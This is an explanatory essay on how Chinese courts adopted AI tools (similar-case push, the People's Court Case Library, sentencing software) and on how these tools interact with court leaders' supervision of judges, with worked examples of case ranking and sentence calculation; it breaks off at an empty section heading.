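# What the use of AI in Chinese courts shows about oversight

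## How Chinese courts work and why they adopted AI

"Smart court" (*zhihui fayuan*) is the official Chinese name for a court whose filing, hearings, judgments and management run on digital systems, many of which use artificial intelligence (AI). The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, which also issues policy and rules to all lower courts, has promoted smart courts since 2016. Their software finds similar past cases, suggests sentences, warns when a draft judgment departs from the norm, tracks the procedural steps a judge takes and, since 2024, drafts the reasoning of judgments. According to The China Story's *Smart Courts*, a human judge still decides the case, with the software as an aid.

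How much of a check that judge is on the software depends on how free the judge is to disagree with it, which depends on the judge's position in the court. Chinese judges work under superiors who can ask about a pending case and, through certain channels, get the outcome changed. The courts adopted AI while the SPC was rewriting the rules on the relationship between judges and these superiors.

### Who decides a case

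China has four levels of court: basic courts, intermediate courts, provincial high courts and the SPC. *Development of China's Court Informatization in 2016 and Prospect for 2017* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 3,520 courts.

Most cases are routine, and a single judge hears them. According to the summary of the law in *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024), a collegiate panel of three, five or seven members hears the rest, and the court president or the head of the division appoints its presiding judge. One member, the responsible judge, examines the evidence, speaks first when the panel deliberates and writes the judgment.

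A panel that is unsure of the law can take its question to the professional judges' meeting, which brings together judges from the same field, such as civil or criminal law. The meeting's advice is not binding, but panels do seem to follow it. One intermediate court in Chongqing reported that panels adopted about 80% of the advice, a figure the SPC repeated in its white paper, published as China Daily's *China issues white paper on judicial reform of Chinese courts* (2017).

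The adjudication committee has more power, and its decisions bind the panel. It consists of the court's senior members and takes up hard questions of law and major cases that touch on diplomacy, security or social stability. Its members work from the panel's report and the case file. They vote in order of rank, the most junior first and the chair last, presumably so that nobody simply follows the chair.

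The president, the vice-presidents and the heads of division lead the court and stand above all of these. They are administrators and Party members as well as judges. They answer for the political correctness of their subordinates' work and have a large influence on judges' careers.

### From approval to responsibility

Before the reforms of the mid-2010s, a judgment had no force until a court leader had signed it. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes how a front-line judge, often a junior one, usually reported complicated cases to the presiding judge, who could take them to a meeting of the division. The division head and senior colleagues gave their views there and decided whether the case should go up to the adjudication committee. If they expected public controversy, the decision might become more political than legal. This case-approval system gave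 a great deal of discretion to people who had not heard the case. It was also opaque, led to corruption, and let judges shift the blame.

The SPC ended it with the judicial responsibility reform, whose slogan was that those who hear a case should decide it and those who decide should answer for it. He Xiaorong, the director of the SPC's reform office, said at a press conference that the reasons for the reform were that the caseload had grown, trials were sometimes poor and courts had misjudged some cases, according to China Daily's *SPC issues guidance on improving judicial responsibility system* (2015).

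The main text of the reform is the Supreme People's Court's 2015 *Several Opinions on Improving the Judicial Responsibility System* (最高人民法院关于完善人民法院司法责任制的若干意见). Court leaders may no longer review or sign judgments in cases they did not hear, unless the adjudication committee decided the case. They may indicate how they think such a case should be decided only in the committee or the professional judges' meeting. Judges are responsible for life for the quality of the cases they handle.

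Judges bear lifelong responsibility only for breaking the law on purpose, or for gross negligence that leads to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. If a court reverses a judgment on retrial, the original judge is not liable when new evidence explains the change, or when the judge can reasonably defend having read the law differently. Under the SPC's rules, when the adjudication committee overrules a panel and gets the case wrong, the committee members who voted with the majority are responsible and the panel is not. This gives judges who worry about blame a reason to send hard cases to the committee.

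Separate rules from March 2015 require judicial staff to record interference in a case by any official, including court leaders (Xinhua 2015). Staff who fail to do so receive a warning or a circulated criticism the first time and formal discipline after that.

### What leaders may still supervise

The reform partly worked. Papagianneas reviews studies which found that judges, now liable for life, resisted their leaders' interventions more than before. Some leaders also stopped asking judges about cases, because they feared that a question might be recorded as interference and damage their careers. The SPC had ended their power to sign off on judgments but had told them in the same document to keep up "trial supervision and management", meaning monitoring cases, requesting reports and referring cases for collective discussion. It had not specified what measures this allowed. Leaders also worried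 that judges had grown too powerful, that similar cases were ending differently and that leaders were losing control over sensitive cases.

The cases that leaders are supposed to supervise are called the Four Types of cases. The SPC listed them in 2015 and widened the list in a November 2021 guiding opinion.

| 2015 opinions | 2021 guiding opinion |
|---|---|
| Group disputes that may affect social stability | Mass disputes, or cases of widespread public concern, that may affect social stability |
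| Difficult and complicated cases with a significant impact on society | Major, difficult, complex or sensitive cases |
| Cases that may conflict with judgments in similar cases by the same court or a higher one | The same, extended to other rulings; the comparison covers the past three years and pending cases |
| Cases in which someone reports that the judge has broken the law | The same |

Finder and Papagianneas point out in *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases* that "sensitive" could cover a case in any field of law. Another article lets leaders use the same measures on cases outside the list, such as when a court intends to impose a death sentence or acquit a defendant.

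The guiding opinion also allows a leader to request a report, read the file, attend the hearing, ask the panel to reconsider, refer the case to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee, or report it to the court above. None of this counts as interference if leaders stay within their authority, but they still cannot change the panel's decision directly. Under the 2015 opinions, the advice of the professional judges' meeting is non-binding, but the adjudication committee's decision binds the panel, although Papagianneas describes both as non-binding. A leader who disagrees with a panel can therefore send the case to a committee that can overrule it, and the court president chairs that committee.

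Leaders must record their supervision in the case file and on the court's digital platform, in a part of the record that lawyers cannot see. Xin He, whose 2021 study Papagianneas cites, found that leaders in the courts he surveyed avoided making the record because it could trigger an investigation, and they had enough influence over judges' careers to keep the judges quiet. Wang (2020) found that the duty alone made leaders hesitate before intervening. Both findings can be true, since a leader who hesitates may either stay out of the case or speak to the judge privately and leave no record.

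All of this depends on someone noticing that a case belongs on the list. In one province, according to its high court, staff at the filing desk had reported sensitive cases largely as they saw fit, and leaders learned of some too late. Judges may also have reasons not to report a case, and the SPC made concealing a Four Types case a ground for liability. Conflict with earlier rulings is the hardest feature to spot because nobody can remember three years of judgments by several courts, though a computer can at least search them. Article 13 of the guiding opinion therefore calls on courts to use their smart court systems to identify Four Types cases, remind judges to report them and prompt leaders to supervise.

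### The smart court programme

The SPC also wanted help with a growing caseload. Local courts accepted 19.5 million cases in 2015, 24.7% more than the year before, according to the SPC's annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2016). In 2021, local and specialised courts together accepted 33.5 million, according to the SPC's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2022). Over the same period, another reform reduced the number of people entitled to judge cases, to keep the better qualified, and this left those who remained with more work.

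Some of the groundwork dates from 2013, when the SPC opened China Judgments Online, a public website of court judgments. By November 2022 it held more than 137 million decisions, which gave developers data for search and prediction tools. The programme itself began in 2016. Tian and colleagues count 55 key tasks in the SPC's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020. The court also promised an intelligent information system by 2017. China Daily (2016) presented this as a measure against corruption because litigants would know why they had won or lost.

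In 2017 the SPC issued its Opinion on Accelerating Smart Court Construction, which Papagianneas considers the most important document of the programme. The Opinion defines smart courts as courts that use advanced information systems to handle all business online, disclose the whole process in accordance with the law and provide "all-round intelligent services". Courts were to develop programs that record every procedural step, so that superiors could supervise a case while it was in progress or afterwards.

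The SPC set the goals and left much of the development to local courts, which often worked with technology companies. As a result, there is no standard smart court. Hebei's courts built a system that automatically showed judges similar cases. In Guizhou, police, prosecutors and courts shared a platform that blocked evidence that fell short of a preset standard from moving to the next stage of a criminal case. The SPC's white paper, as printed in China Daily, includes both examples, along with a case-weighting system that Shanghai's high court used to measure judges' workloads.

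In its plan for 2019 to 2023, the SPC stated that every court now fully recorded and monitored its case information. It also complained that technical standards were not good enough, that departments exchanged little data, and that some courts had put their effort into building tools rather than using them. The plan also contains the programme's best-known image, a "digital iron cage" around judges. National rules followed for online litigation in 2021 and for AI in 2022.

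The stated aims hardly changed in these years. Courts were to get through their caseload, decide similar cases alike, leave less room for corruption and let superiors see what judges were doing. Papagianneas argues that the last aim ties the programme to the responsibility reform. He says software lets judges decide ordinary cases alone while alerting leaders to the few in which the Party wants a say, so the SPC need not choose between independent judging and political control. Stern and colleagues (2021), whose work he discusses, suspected that the programme had more to do with winning political credit for using technology than with running courts better. The policy texts support Papagianneas's reading of what the SPC wanted, because the SPC assigned the detection of sensitive cases to software in a numbered article. They cannot show whether the courts achieved what the SPC wanted.

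### What kinds of evidence exist

The SPC's policy texts are good evidence of what it ordered and when. They can also show, indirectly, what had been going wrong. When the SPC explained its 2021 guiding opinion, it complained that some courts had neglected supervision and that others had in effect brought back the case-approval system. The SPC has little to gain from inventing such failures, so these admissions deserve more trust than the successes it reports alongside them.

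The same goes for the annual reports on court informatization compiled by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute. The research offices of local courts write many of the chapters, each on its own court's project, and the projects serve as "model cases" for others to copy. These chapters are often the only detailed account of what a system takes in, what it puts out and who receives the result. Papagianneas, who drew on them for his study of two supervision platforms in Jiangxi and Yibin, says they are fairly accurate because officials write them for other officials. That is persuasive for the descriptions of what the systems do, but less so for the reported results, since a court reporting to its superiors on its own project has an incentive to say that it worked. He also notes that his article does not examine how judicial officers use the systems.

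Court statistics mostly count installed systems. By early 2017, according to the white paper in China Daily, 99% of courts had a case information management system, but this figure doesn't measure how many judges relied on it. When courts do report an effect, they rarely give a comparison. The white paper says a shared online platform for traffic accidents helped one Hangzhou district court halve its compensation claims in 2016, but it gives no figures for similar courts without the platform. Some figures are carelessly reported. According to the white paper, judges and panels in Shanghai decide 99.99% of cases directly and adjudication committees receive 0.1%, which adds up to more than 100%. An earlier official text, China Daily's *Judicial Reform of Chinese Courts* (2016), gives the first figure as 99.9%.

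Interviews and fieldwork can reveal what official documents don't record, such as conversations in the corridor or an alert that everyone dismisses, but they are the hardest evidence to get. Papagianneas planned to observe how software affects judges' decisions, but lost access to China when the COVID-19 pandemic began. He later sent a short questionnaire to a few judges through personal contacts, and one answered. That judge treated the smart court as a technical matter and avoided the questions about fairness. Others had declined because their superiors refused permission, citing his university. Researchers based in China have better access, but their informants' careers also depend on court leaders.

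Researchers can isolate the effect of a machine's advice in an experiment by giving people the same case file with and without a recommendation and comparing their decisions. Unlike Chinese judges, the participants have no division head who may see the alert, and they are not liable for their decisions for life.

Studies of published judgments can cover many cases, so a researcher can test whether sentences for the same offence moved closer together after a court installed a system. However, a judgment does not show whether the judge opened the tool, what it recommended or what an earlier draft contained. In 2021 the SPC also began to cut back what is available on China Judgments Online. Luo and Kellogg (2022), whom Papagianneas cites, found that large numbers of criminal and administrative cases had disappeared, often ones that officials might consider sensitive. A search now returns only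 the first 600 results. If unusual judgments are more likely to disappear than ordinary ones, the remaining record will look more consistent even if judges decide cases as they did before.

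## Similar-case search and similar-case push

Chinese judges apply statutes and the SPC's interpretations of them. As in other civil-law systems, an earlier judgment does not bind a later court, but the courts have set up two ways of putting earlier judgments in front of a judge. In a similar-case search, the judge looks for past cases that resemble the pending one. In a similar-case push, software identifies what the pending case is about and automatically displays matching judgments. A judge may ignore a push, but the search has been compulsory in some cases since 2020, and a 2024 rule appears to extend that requirement to all cases.

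### Why consistency matters without binding precedent

Statutes leave gaps, and two judges can read the same article differently. Zhang Qi, in *On Why Similar Cases Should Be Judged Similarly*, argues that deciding like cases alike is a basic requirement of formal justice and keeps judges' discretion within limits. It also means that judges need not start every case from scratch and that people can predict what a court will do, as Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* (2020) points out. In a survey of ten pilot courts in Sichuan in 2011 and 2012, which Zhang cites, 93.7% of the judges said they habitually looked for similar cases.

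According to The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019), the SPC also promoted "similar judgments for similar cases" during the reforms of 2014 to 2017 so that trials would be effectively supervised. Judgments were to be compared with earlier decisions by the same court and the court above it. This suited court leaders who had just lost the power to sign off on judgments, since they could spot an odd result without having heard the case.

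The legal scholar Donald Clarke thinks the practice resembles a bureaucracy trying to reduce its error rate. In comments printed in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts*, he contrasts this with the common-law idea of respect for precedent. He notes that Chinese judges give little weight to cases more than three years old, an age limit that common-law precedents do not have.

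China's closest equivalent to precedent is the guiding case, a finished case from any court that the SPC has edited and its adjudication committee has approved. The first four appeared in December 2011, and there were 229 by May 2024, according to Xu's *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System*. A court must "refer to" (*canzhao*) a guiding case if the case before it has similar basic facts and law. Xu prefers "consult and follow" to this usual translation because *canzhao* is stronger than *cankao*, the verb the SPC uses for all other cases. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), a court may quote a guiding case in its reasoning but may not cite it as the legal basis of its decision.

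### How a push works

The SPC launched a similar-case push system on 5 January 2018, as China Daily's *China further promotes smart court construction* (2018) reported. Faxin, an SPC platform for case analysis and search, has its own version, Faxin Smart Push. Provinces such as Hebei built others. The systems differ, but a push generally takes four steps.

The software first has to extract the facts and the disputed issues from the case file. On Faxin, the user uploads the details of a case and the system breaks them down and labels them, according to *中国法院信息化发展报告* (Li and Tian 2020), the English edition of the 2017 blue book on court informatization. When similar-case push is built into the court's case-handling system, it can take the documents directly from that system.

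Next, the system turns the case into a form a computer can compare with other cases. One method is a fixed list of tags, such as "road accident" or "victim over 70", so that every judgment becomes a row of ones and zeros. Another is a vector, a long list of numbers computed from the text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A judge can check tags quickly, but they miss anything the list leaves out. Vectors handle synonyms better, but nobody can tell from the numbers why the system rated two cases as similar.

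The system then scores every past judgment by its similarity to the pending case and ranks them, perhaps favouring recent cases or higher courts. Finally, it shows the judge the top of the list. A judge with a heavy caseload is unlikely to read a judgment on the tenth page.

In *A Survey of Similar-Case Retrieval Technology*, Xie, Yin and Qiao (2024) compared Faxin with China Judgments Online and Peking University's commercial database. They concluded that most retrieval platforms were still at an early stage, largely because they lacked stable algorithms with explainable results.

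### A ranking that misleads

Guiding Case 24, which judges use most, concerns a car that hit an elderly pedestrian on a crossing. The collision was minor, but the pedestrian had osteoporosis and suffered a serious fracture. Experts estimated that the bone condition contributed 25% to the injury. The court still refused to reduce the compensation, because being frail does not put a person at fault and the pedestrian had done nothing to cause the accident.

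Suppose a judge is hearing a 75-year-old pedestrian's claim against a driver. The pedestrian, who also has osteoporosis, walked onto the crossing against a red light and broke a hip. The driver wants the compensation reduced. The database holds two past cases. Case A follows Guiding Case 24 and has the same facts, except that the light was green, and the court awarded full compensation. In case B, a young, healthy cyclist rode through a red light and broke an arm, and the court reduced the award because the cyclist was partly at fault.

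| Tag | Pending case | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road accident, claim against driver | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fracture | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dispute over reducing compensation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Victim a pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accident on a crossing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Victim over 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Osteoporosis | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Victim partly at fault | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A common score, cosine similarity, divides the number of shared tags by the square root of the product of the two cases' tag counts. Case A gets 7/√(8 × 7), or about 0.94. Case B gets 4/√(8 × 4), or about 0.71. The system therefore ranks case A first, although case A was decided as it was because the victim was blameless, which is not true of the pending case. Case B, which deals with the victim's fault, comes second, and the judge may never see it if the database holds hundreds of cases like A.

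The designer could give the fault tag more weight. With these numbers, case B overtakes case A only once that tag counts for more than four ordinary ones. But the same weight would spoil the ranking in a dispute about medical bills, where nobody contests fault. The right weight depends on the legal question, which is the judge's job to work out. Comparing the files as vectors doesn't solve this, because the pending case and case A would share pages on the crossing, the fracture and the bone condition, and differ in a sentence about the light. A current language model would probably pick out that sentence if told to compare the two cases, but a system that only ranks by overall resemblance has no step for doing so.

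A similarity score contains none of the reasoning a judge must add when applying a similar case, which Yang Zhiwen describes in *Judicial Reasoning in the Application of Similar Cases*. The judge needs a general rule to support the analogy between two cases, which here would be that a victim's fault reduces the award. The judge must then address the objection that some difference matters, or that an important similarity is missing. If the similarities and differences are equally important, the judge has to weigh them.

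### When a judge must search

The SPC's 2020 guiding opinions on similar-case search took effect on 31 July of that year. In the Library of Congress summary, they require a search when:

- someone proposes sending the case to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee;
- the rule for deciding the case is unclear, or courts have not settled on one;
- a court president or head of division demands a search under the power to supervise;
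- other circumstances call for it.

The first and third of these mostly concern cases that already interest the judge's superiors or colleagues. Zhu and Hong (2024), in *The Practical Path of the Similar Judicial Case Retrieval Mechanism*, want to limit the duty to cases where the rule is missing or unclear. They stress that "must" applies to starting the search, and that the judge remains free to reject the results. They also fear that burdensome rules would lead judges to search only as a formality. Xu reads the duty more broadly, as an integral part of a judge's work, because leaders supervise so many kinds of case and the last category is so flexible. In December 2021 the SPC clarified when its own judges must search, according to CMS's *PRC Supreme People's Court Enacts New Document to Unify Standards for Application* (2021).

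The responsible judge does the search and answers for its accuracy. Judges search guiding cases first, then the SPC's other published cases and judgments, then those of the provincial high court, and finally those of their own court and the court directly above it. Apart from guiding cases, they should prefer cases from the past three years. Once they find a similar case at one level, they may stop. This saves time, but a judge who stops early won't discover whether lower courts have decided the point differently.

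The opinions define similar cases as ones that resemble each other in their basic facts, disputed points or legal issues. Sixth Tone calls this vague and asks whether a four-year-old high court judgment outranks a recent one from an intermediate court. It says basic courts will probably follow the intermediate court anyway, because their cases usually end there on appeal. Xu found a judge who admitted this, writing that a decision of the intermediate court above him had a "weak, latent binding force".

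Accuracy was a concern. Sixth Tone reports that in July 2020 a legal blogger revealed that at least 20 courts had cited an SPC opinion that did not exist. Some judges may have found it through an ordinary search engine.

The judge must write up the search in the trial report or in a separate report for the case file. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), the write-up must name the platform and search method and explain how the judge used the results. When a party cites a guiding case, the judgment itself must state whether the court referred to it and why. For any other case a party cites, the court may respond as it sees fit, including orally at the hearing. Susan Finder, who writes the blog, expected judges to prefer to respond orally, because a written answer creates more risk for them under the judicial responsibility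 system.

### The People's Court Case Library

On 27 February 2024 the SPC opened the People's Court Case Library, a public database of cases that it has edited and approved. It started with 3,711 cases, including 1,643 civil and 1,453 criminal ones, according to Mondaq's *The People's Court Case Database Is Open to the Public*. Each is either a guiding case or a reference case, a new class that ranks just below guiding cases. By 23 December 2025 the library held 5,216 reference cases, according to Supreme People’s Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases*.

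The library's working procedures, issued in May 2024, changed the judge's duties as well as the pool of cases. Under Article 19, as translated in Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*, courts at all levels are to search the library when hearing a case and decide with reference to similar cases in it. Finder (2024), in *Update on the People’s Court Case Database*, takes this to apply only when a judge is doing a similar-case search anyway. Article 19 contains no such limit, and neither does the account by the SPC's research staff, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Several Important Issues of the People's Court Case Library*. The text therefore seems to cover every case a court hears, though practice may differ.

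Judges may borrow the reasoning of a library case but may not base a judgment on the case. If a prosecutor or a party cites one, the court must respond in its written reasons. This duty used to cover only the guiding cases but now extends to thousands of reference cases. It doesn't cover the ordinary judgments that parties cite most often, as Han Xiaoan (2024) points out in *The Procedure and Method for Judges to Respond to Similar Cases*. Han, who is affiliated with an intermediate court in Suzhou, proposes that the parties first argue over whether a cited case is similar and that the judge then explain in writing why the court is or isn't following it.

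Finder asked a handful of experienced judges in big cities about the library. All said they would consult it, because they had to and because it helped with similar cases. Several complained that it held too few cases on any one subject for a proper comparison. One said the case descriptions were too abstract and left out too many facts, and that without party names or case numbers it was hard to trace the original judgment. In a case like the pedestrian's, a judge cannot notice that a decisive fact differs if the editor has cut it from the summary.

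### What judges did with earlier cases

Xu's study is the largest independent test of how far these rules affect judgments. He and his assistants searched China Judgments Online for judgments from 2019 to 2021 that mentioned guiding cases, and for judgments of any date that mentioned similar-case search. The searches returned 10,105 judgments. Xu removed the many that used "guiding case" loosely for other kinds of cases, and merged the many that belonged to the same dispute or series of disputes. This left 806 cases that involved guiding cases and 2,883 that involved similar-case search.

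| What the court did | Guiding cases | Similar-case search |
|---|---|---|
| Cited or applied an earlier case | 197 (24.4%) | 171 (5.9%) |
| Considered earlier cases but did not apply them | 74 (9.2%) | 247 (8.6%) |
| Gave no response to a litigant's citation or request | 524 (65.0%) | 2,458 (85.3%) |
| Other, or found no similar case | 11 (1.4%) | 7 (0.2%) |

Judges mostly used guiding cases that they had found themselves. They cited one on their own initiative in 173 cases. Litigants cited one in 622 cases. Courts followed 24 of these citations, rejected 74 and did not respond to the other 524 (84%), although the SPC's rules require a written response. The lack of any mention of similar-case searches in judgments is less damning, because the 2020 opinions let judges reply outside the judgment. One intermediate court also pointed out that a judge may have searched without saying so in the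 judgment.

Guo Feng, a former SPC judge quoted by Supreme People's Court Monitor, calls guiding cases "de facto binding", and much of the English-language literature agrees, reasoning that a judge who disregards one risks reversal on appeal. Xu's study found no judgment in which an appeal court expressly overturned a decision because the lower court had misapplied or failed to apply a guiding case. In a couple of cases, an appeal court ordered a new trial because the lower court had not responded to a citation, but another appeal court dismissed the same omission as a minor defect. Judges could also avoid applying a guiding case by saying in a single sentence that the facts were different. In *On Departing from Guiding Cases and Its Limits*, Lu Xingfu describes other ways judges avoid them, such as invoking the public interest or objecting that China is not a case-law country, and proposes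 letting parties appeal directly to the SPC when a court departs from a guiding case.

Xu's method misses judges who follow a guiding case without naming it. In the annual counts by Guo and Sun, two editors of a commercial legal database, more than half of the uses between 2019 and 2021 did not name the case. The totals are still small. Guo and Sun (2024), in *最高人民法院指导性案例2023年度司法应用报告*, analysed 11,286 cases that had applied the 224 guiding cases then in existence, while Chinese courts resolved 28.7 million cases in 2020 alone. By the end of 2022, more than half of China's courts had never cited a guiding case.

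Some judges also used similar-case search to establish facts, a use that nobody seems to have planned. One looked up what courts in the same city usually awarded per day for the loss of a lorry, to save the parties the cost of proving it. A court deciding whether a married couple shared a debt considered what the wife had said about their finances in two earlier cases about a different debt. It is unclear whether the creditor knew of those cases. Courts also check how many compensation claims a consumer has brought, to see whether the person buys defective goods in order to sue. When one such claimant complained of an invasion of privacy, the appeal court replied that the lower court was doing its job. Such a search can bring in evidence that neither side has produced, and the rules on similar cases do not cover how a party might contest it.

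### Faults that insiders and users describe

*From Experiential Rationality to Digital Rationality* (Xiao, Ji and Niu, 2024) sorts the faults of embedded push into four groups: infrastructure, information processing, algorithm governance, and the way judges refer to and cite the cases. Xiao, Ji and Niu are members of the Hongkou district court in Shanghai, and one belongs to its Party leadership group. Their list deserves some trust because they still value the technology, and people who work in a court have little reason to exaggerate its failings in print. They do not report how often each fault occurs.

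Their remedies suggest what they think the causes are. They want to rebuild the data around the People's Court Case Library and base the retrieval algorithm on a map of the elements that make up each type of case. Such a map might help with the red-light problem if it marked which elements decide which questions. They also want to add warnings when a judgment deviates from similar ones, which would make a push considerably harder to ignore.

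*Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (Guan, Zou and colleagues, 2025) studied how five people search for precedents. The participants were mostly junior lawyers recruited through personal contacts, and none was a judge. They thought aloud while searching or described how they search, and then gave interviews. Finding the right search terms was a large part of the difficulty. One lawyer had to search separately for "year-end bonus" and "annual performance bonus", because courts use both for the same thing and her tools treated them as different. Another switched seven times between the browser and a text editor to write one note.

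The participants usually read the court's reasoning and the disputed issues first and turned to the facts only if those looked relevant, whereas a ranking based mainly on factual similarity starts with the facts. The participants were happy for AI to suggest search terms or summarise long judgments, but they wanted to run the search themselves, and one expected that a summary would probably leave out a point. Five people are too few to show how common these problems are, and judges may search differently. But the control that the participants wanted over the intermediate steps would address the weakness in the pedestrian example, where a judge who sees only the finished ranking cannot tell that the fault tag had so little weight.

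### Who chooses the cases and who sees the reasons

When a push draws on ordinary judgments, no one curates the pool. It depends on what courts upload, and they have uploaded less since 2021. The library, by contrast, contains only cases the SPC admits. Anyone may recommend a case, including lawyers and ordinary citizens, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Guidelines for Chinese Court Case Database* (2024). In Finder's account, the relevant division of the SPC then discusses it, an SPC leader approves the selection, and the research office reviews the form and substance. The SPC can later amend or remove the case. In 2025 the SPC widened the range of cases, especially on technology and business, after suggestions from national lawmakers, according to Cao's *Feedback helps top court upgrade case database* (2026).

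The library generally accepts no more than two reference cases on the same point of law. This spares judges from sorting through contradictory rulings, but a judge who consults only the library learns which answer the SPC has approved but not how many courts have decided otherwise. Judges also have a reason to accept the approved answer, because the working procedures make the use of library cases part of their performance evaluation. Zhang Jie (2024), in *Judging the Similarity of Case Facts in the Application of the People's Court Case Library*, proposes a procedure for challenging the validity of a library case.

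Whether a judge must explain departing from a similar case depends on how the case came up. If a party cites a guiding case or a library case, the judge must respond to it in the judgment. A case that the judge found in a compulsory search belongs in the search report. Neither the 2020 opinions nor the library's published rules on responding to cases appear to require any explanation if the software pushed the case and nobody cited it.

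The search report goes into the internal part of the case file, where the judge's superiors can read it. They have strong reason to do so when the case is headed for the adjudication committee. Reporting a conflict with earlier rulings may also place the case among the Four Types that leaders must supervise, which gives the judge a reason to search less thoroughly. The parties and their lawyers never see the report, and even judgments that mention a search almost never identify the similar cases. Litigants can submit a similar case themselves and demand a response, but they cannot find out which cases the judge read and set aside.

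## Sentencing aids

A sentencing aid proposes a sentence, or a range, from the facts of a criminal case, whereas a similar-case push only shows the judge past judgments. Chinese courts used sentencing software well before the smart court programme. In 2006 the district court of Zichuan, in Shandong province, introduced software that it had developed with a technology company, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system. The SPC later issued national guidelines for calculating sentences, and some sentencing software now uses their rules.

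### Why the SPC wrote guidelines

Chinese criminal law gives judges a wide choice of sentences. Ordinary robbery carries three to ten years in prison, and aggravated robbery carries anything from ten years to death. *Structuring Judicial Discretion in China* (Roberts and Pei, 2015) explains that judges also lacked a common method for choosing a sentence within the range. Its main example is Xu Ting, who in 2006 took more than 170,000 yuan from a faulty cash machine in Guangdong. He received life imprisonment, the public protested, and in 2008 the courts cut the sentence to five years. He Peng, who had taken 429,700 yuan in a similar way in Yunnan, had received life in 2002. After Xu's sentence was reduced, the Supreme People's Court had He Peng's case retried, and he received eight years.

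The SPC tried out sentencing guidelines in 12 local courts in 2008, extended the trial to the whole country in 2010 and put a full version covering 15 common offences into force on 1 January 2014. The SPC and the top prosecution body, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, jointly issued the current version, which has applied since 1 July 2021 and covers 23 offences, as Luo (2021) reported for Xinhua. Provincial high courts add their own detailed rules, so a program that works in one province may need different numbers in another.

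### The arithmetic

The guidelines divide sentencing into three steps. The judge first sets a starting point based on the basic facts that make the act a crime. The judge then adds to it for further facts about the offence, such as a larger sum or more victims, to reach the baseline sentence. Finally, the judge raises or lowers the baseline by a percentage for each aggravating or mitigating factor, considers the case as a whole and fixes the sentence.

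Wang Yijue (2025), in *The Substantive Path of Sentencing Standardisation in the Age of AI*, illustrates the first two steps with a theft of 8,000 yuan, where 3,000 yuan is the threshold for the offence. The first 3,000 yuan determine the starting point and the other 5,000 increase it. Each of the first 3,000 yuan therefore counts more towards the sentence than each of the other 5,000, for no good reason. Peng Yali (2021), in *Judicial Practice and Reconstruction of the Sentencing Guidelines*, proposes counting the whole amount at once.

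In the third step, the judge applies sentencing factors in a fixed order, which Bai Jianjun (2016) summarises from the 2014 guidelines in *Sentencing Prediction Based on Judges' Collective Experience*. The judge first adjusts the baseline for factors such as being a minor, having only attempted the crime, or being an accessory (someone who played a minor part in a joint crime). The judge then adjusts the result for the remaining factors, such as recidivism and confession, adding their percentages together or setting them off against each other. According to Wang Yijue, judges still multiply some factors and add or subtract the rest under the 2021 guidelines, and a 2024 supplement for further offences keeps the three steps.

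For example, a defendant with a baseline sentence of 36 months might receive a 30% reduction for being an accessory, a 20% increase for being a recidivist and a 10% reduction for confessing. These percentages are illustrative.

| Method | Calculation | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Accessory first, then the rest together (the guidelines) | 36 × 0.7 × (1 + 0.2 − 0.1) | 27.7 |
| Everything added and subtracted at once | 36 × (1 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1) | 28.8 |
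| Everything multiplied in turn | 36 × 0.7 × 1.2 × 0.9 | 27.2 |

The order makes little difference here, but it matters more when the reductions are large. If a judge added an accessory's 50% reduction to a further 50% for other reasons, the accessory would go free, but under the guidelines a sentence of 9 months remains.

A pocket calculator can do all of this. It is harder to decide whether the defendant was an accessory and how much that should count. If the judge reduces the sentence by 20% for this instead of 30%, the sentence in the example rises to 31.7 months, a bigger change than any mistake about the order would cause.

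Overlapping factors are a particular problem for sentencing software. Under the 2021 guidelines, a court can cut a sentence by up to 60%, or more for a minor crime, if the defendant pleads guilty and accepts the punishment, and has also surrendered, made an important confession or compensated the victim. But admitting the facts is part of both a confession and a guilty plea. Wang Yijue warns that a system that makes a separate deduction for each rewards the same conduct twice.

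### Applying the rules or predicting the judge

Sentencing software can apply the guidelines, or it can predict the sentence from past judgments.

A program of the first kind needs the rules and the facts of the case. It can show the starting point, every percentage and the order in which it applied them, so a judge who disagrees can point to the step they think is wrong. When the SPC changes a percentage, the developer updates the program to match. But such a program is no better than the guidelines and cannot help with an offence they leave out.

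The second kind learns from past judgments how much each fact has tended to raise or lower the sentence. It can pick up judges' unwritten habits, but it also picks up their mistakes. After a change in the law, it keeps predicting sentences based on the old law until enough new judgments have accumulated.

The simplest predictive tools give an average. The Oxford institute describes software for drunk-driving cases in which the judge selects factors from a list, such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and sees the average sentence in similar past cases. The judge may disregard this average. Averaging works for an offence with few relevant facts, but for other offences there are soon too few matching cases. Bai found more than 8,000 combinations of sentencing factors in about 147,000 traffic cases. He therefore used regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate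 effect of each factor across all cases, so it can give a figure even for a rare combination.

Little Judge Bao (*Xiao Baogong*), a commercial product that courts and prosecutors use, combines the two designs. The user chooses the place, the offence, the facts and the aggravating and mitigating factors from lists. In one example, the program started from a baseline of 66 to 69 months and added a month because of the sum involved. The guidelines allowed a reduction of up to 60%, and the program recommended the full 60%, which gave 27 to 28 months. A 30% reduction would have given 47 to 49 months. Nearly all of the judge's discretion lay in choosing that percentage. The program had already filled it in, and users can change it only if they notice that they have a choice.

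### Shanghai's 206 system and Beijing's Rui Judge

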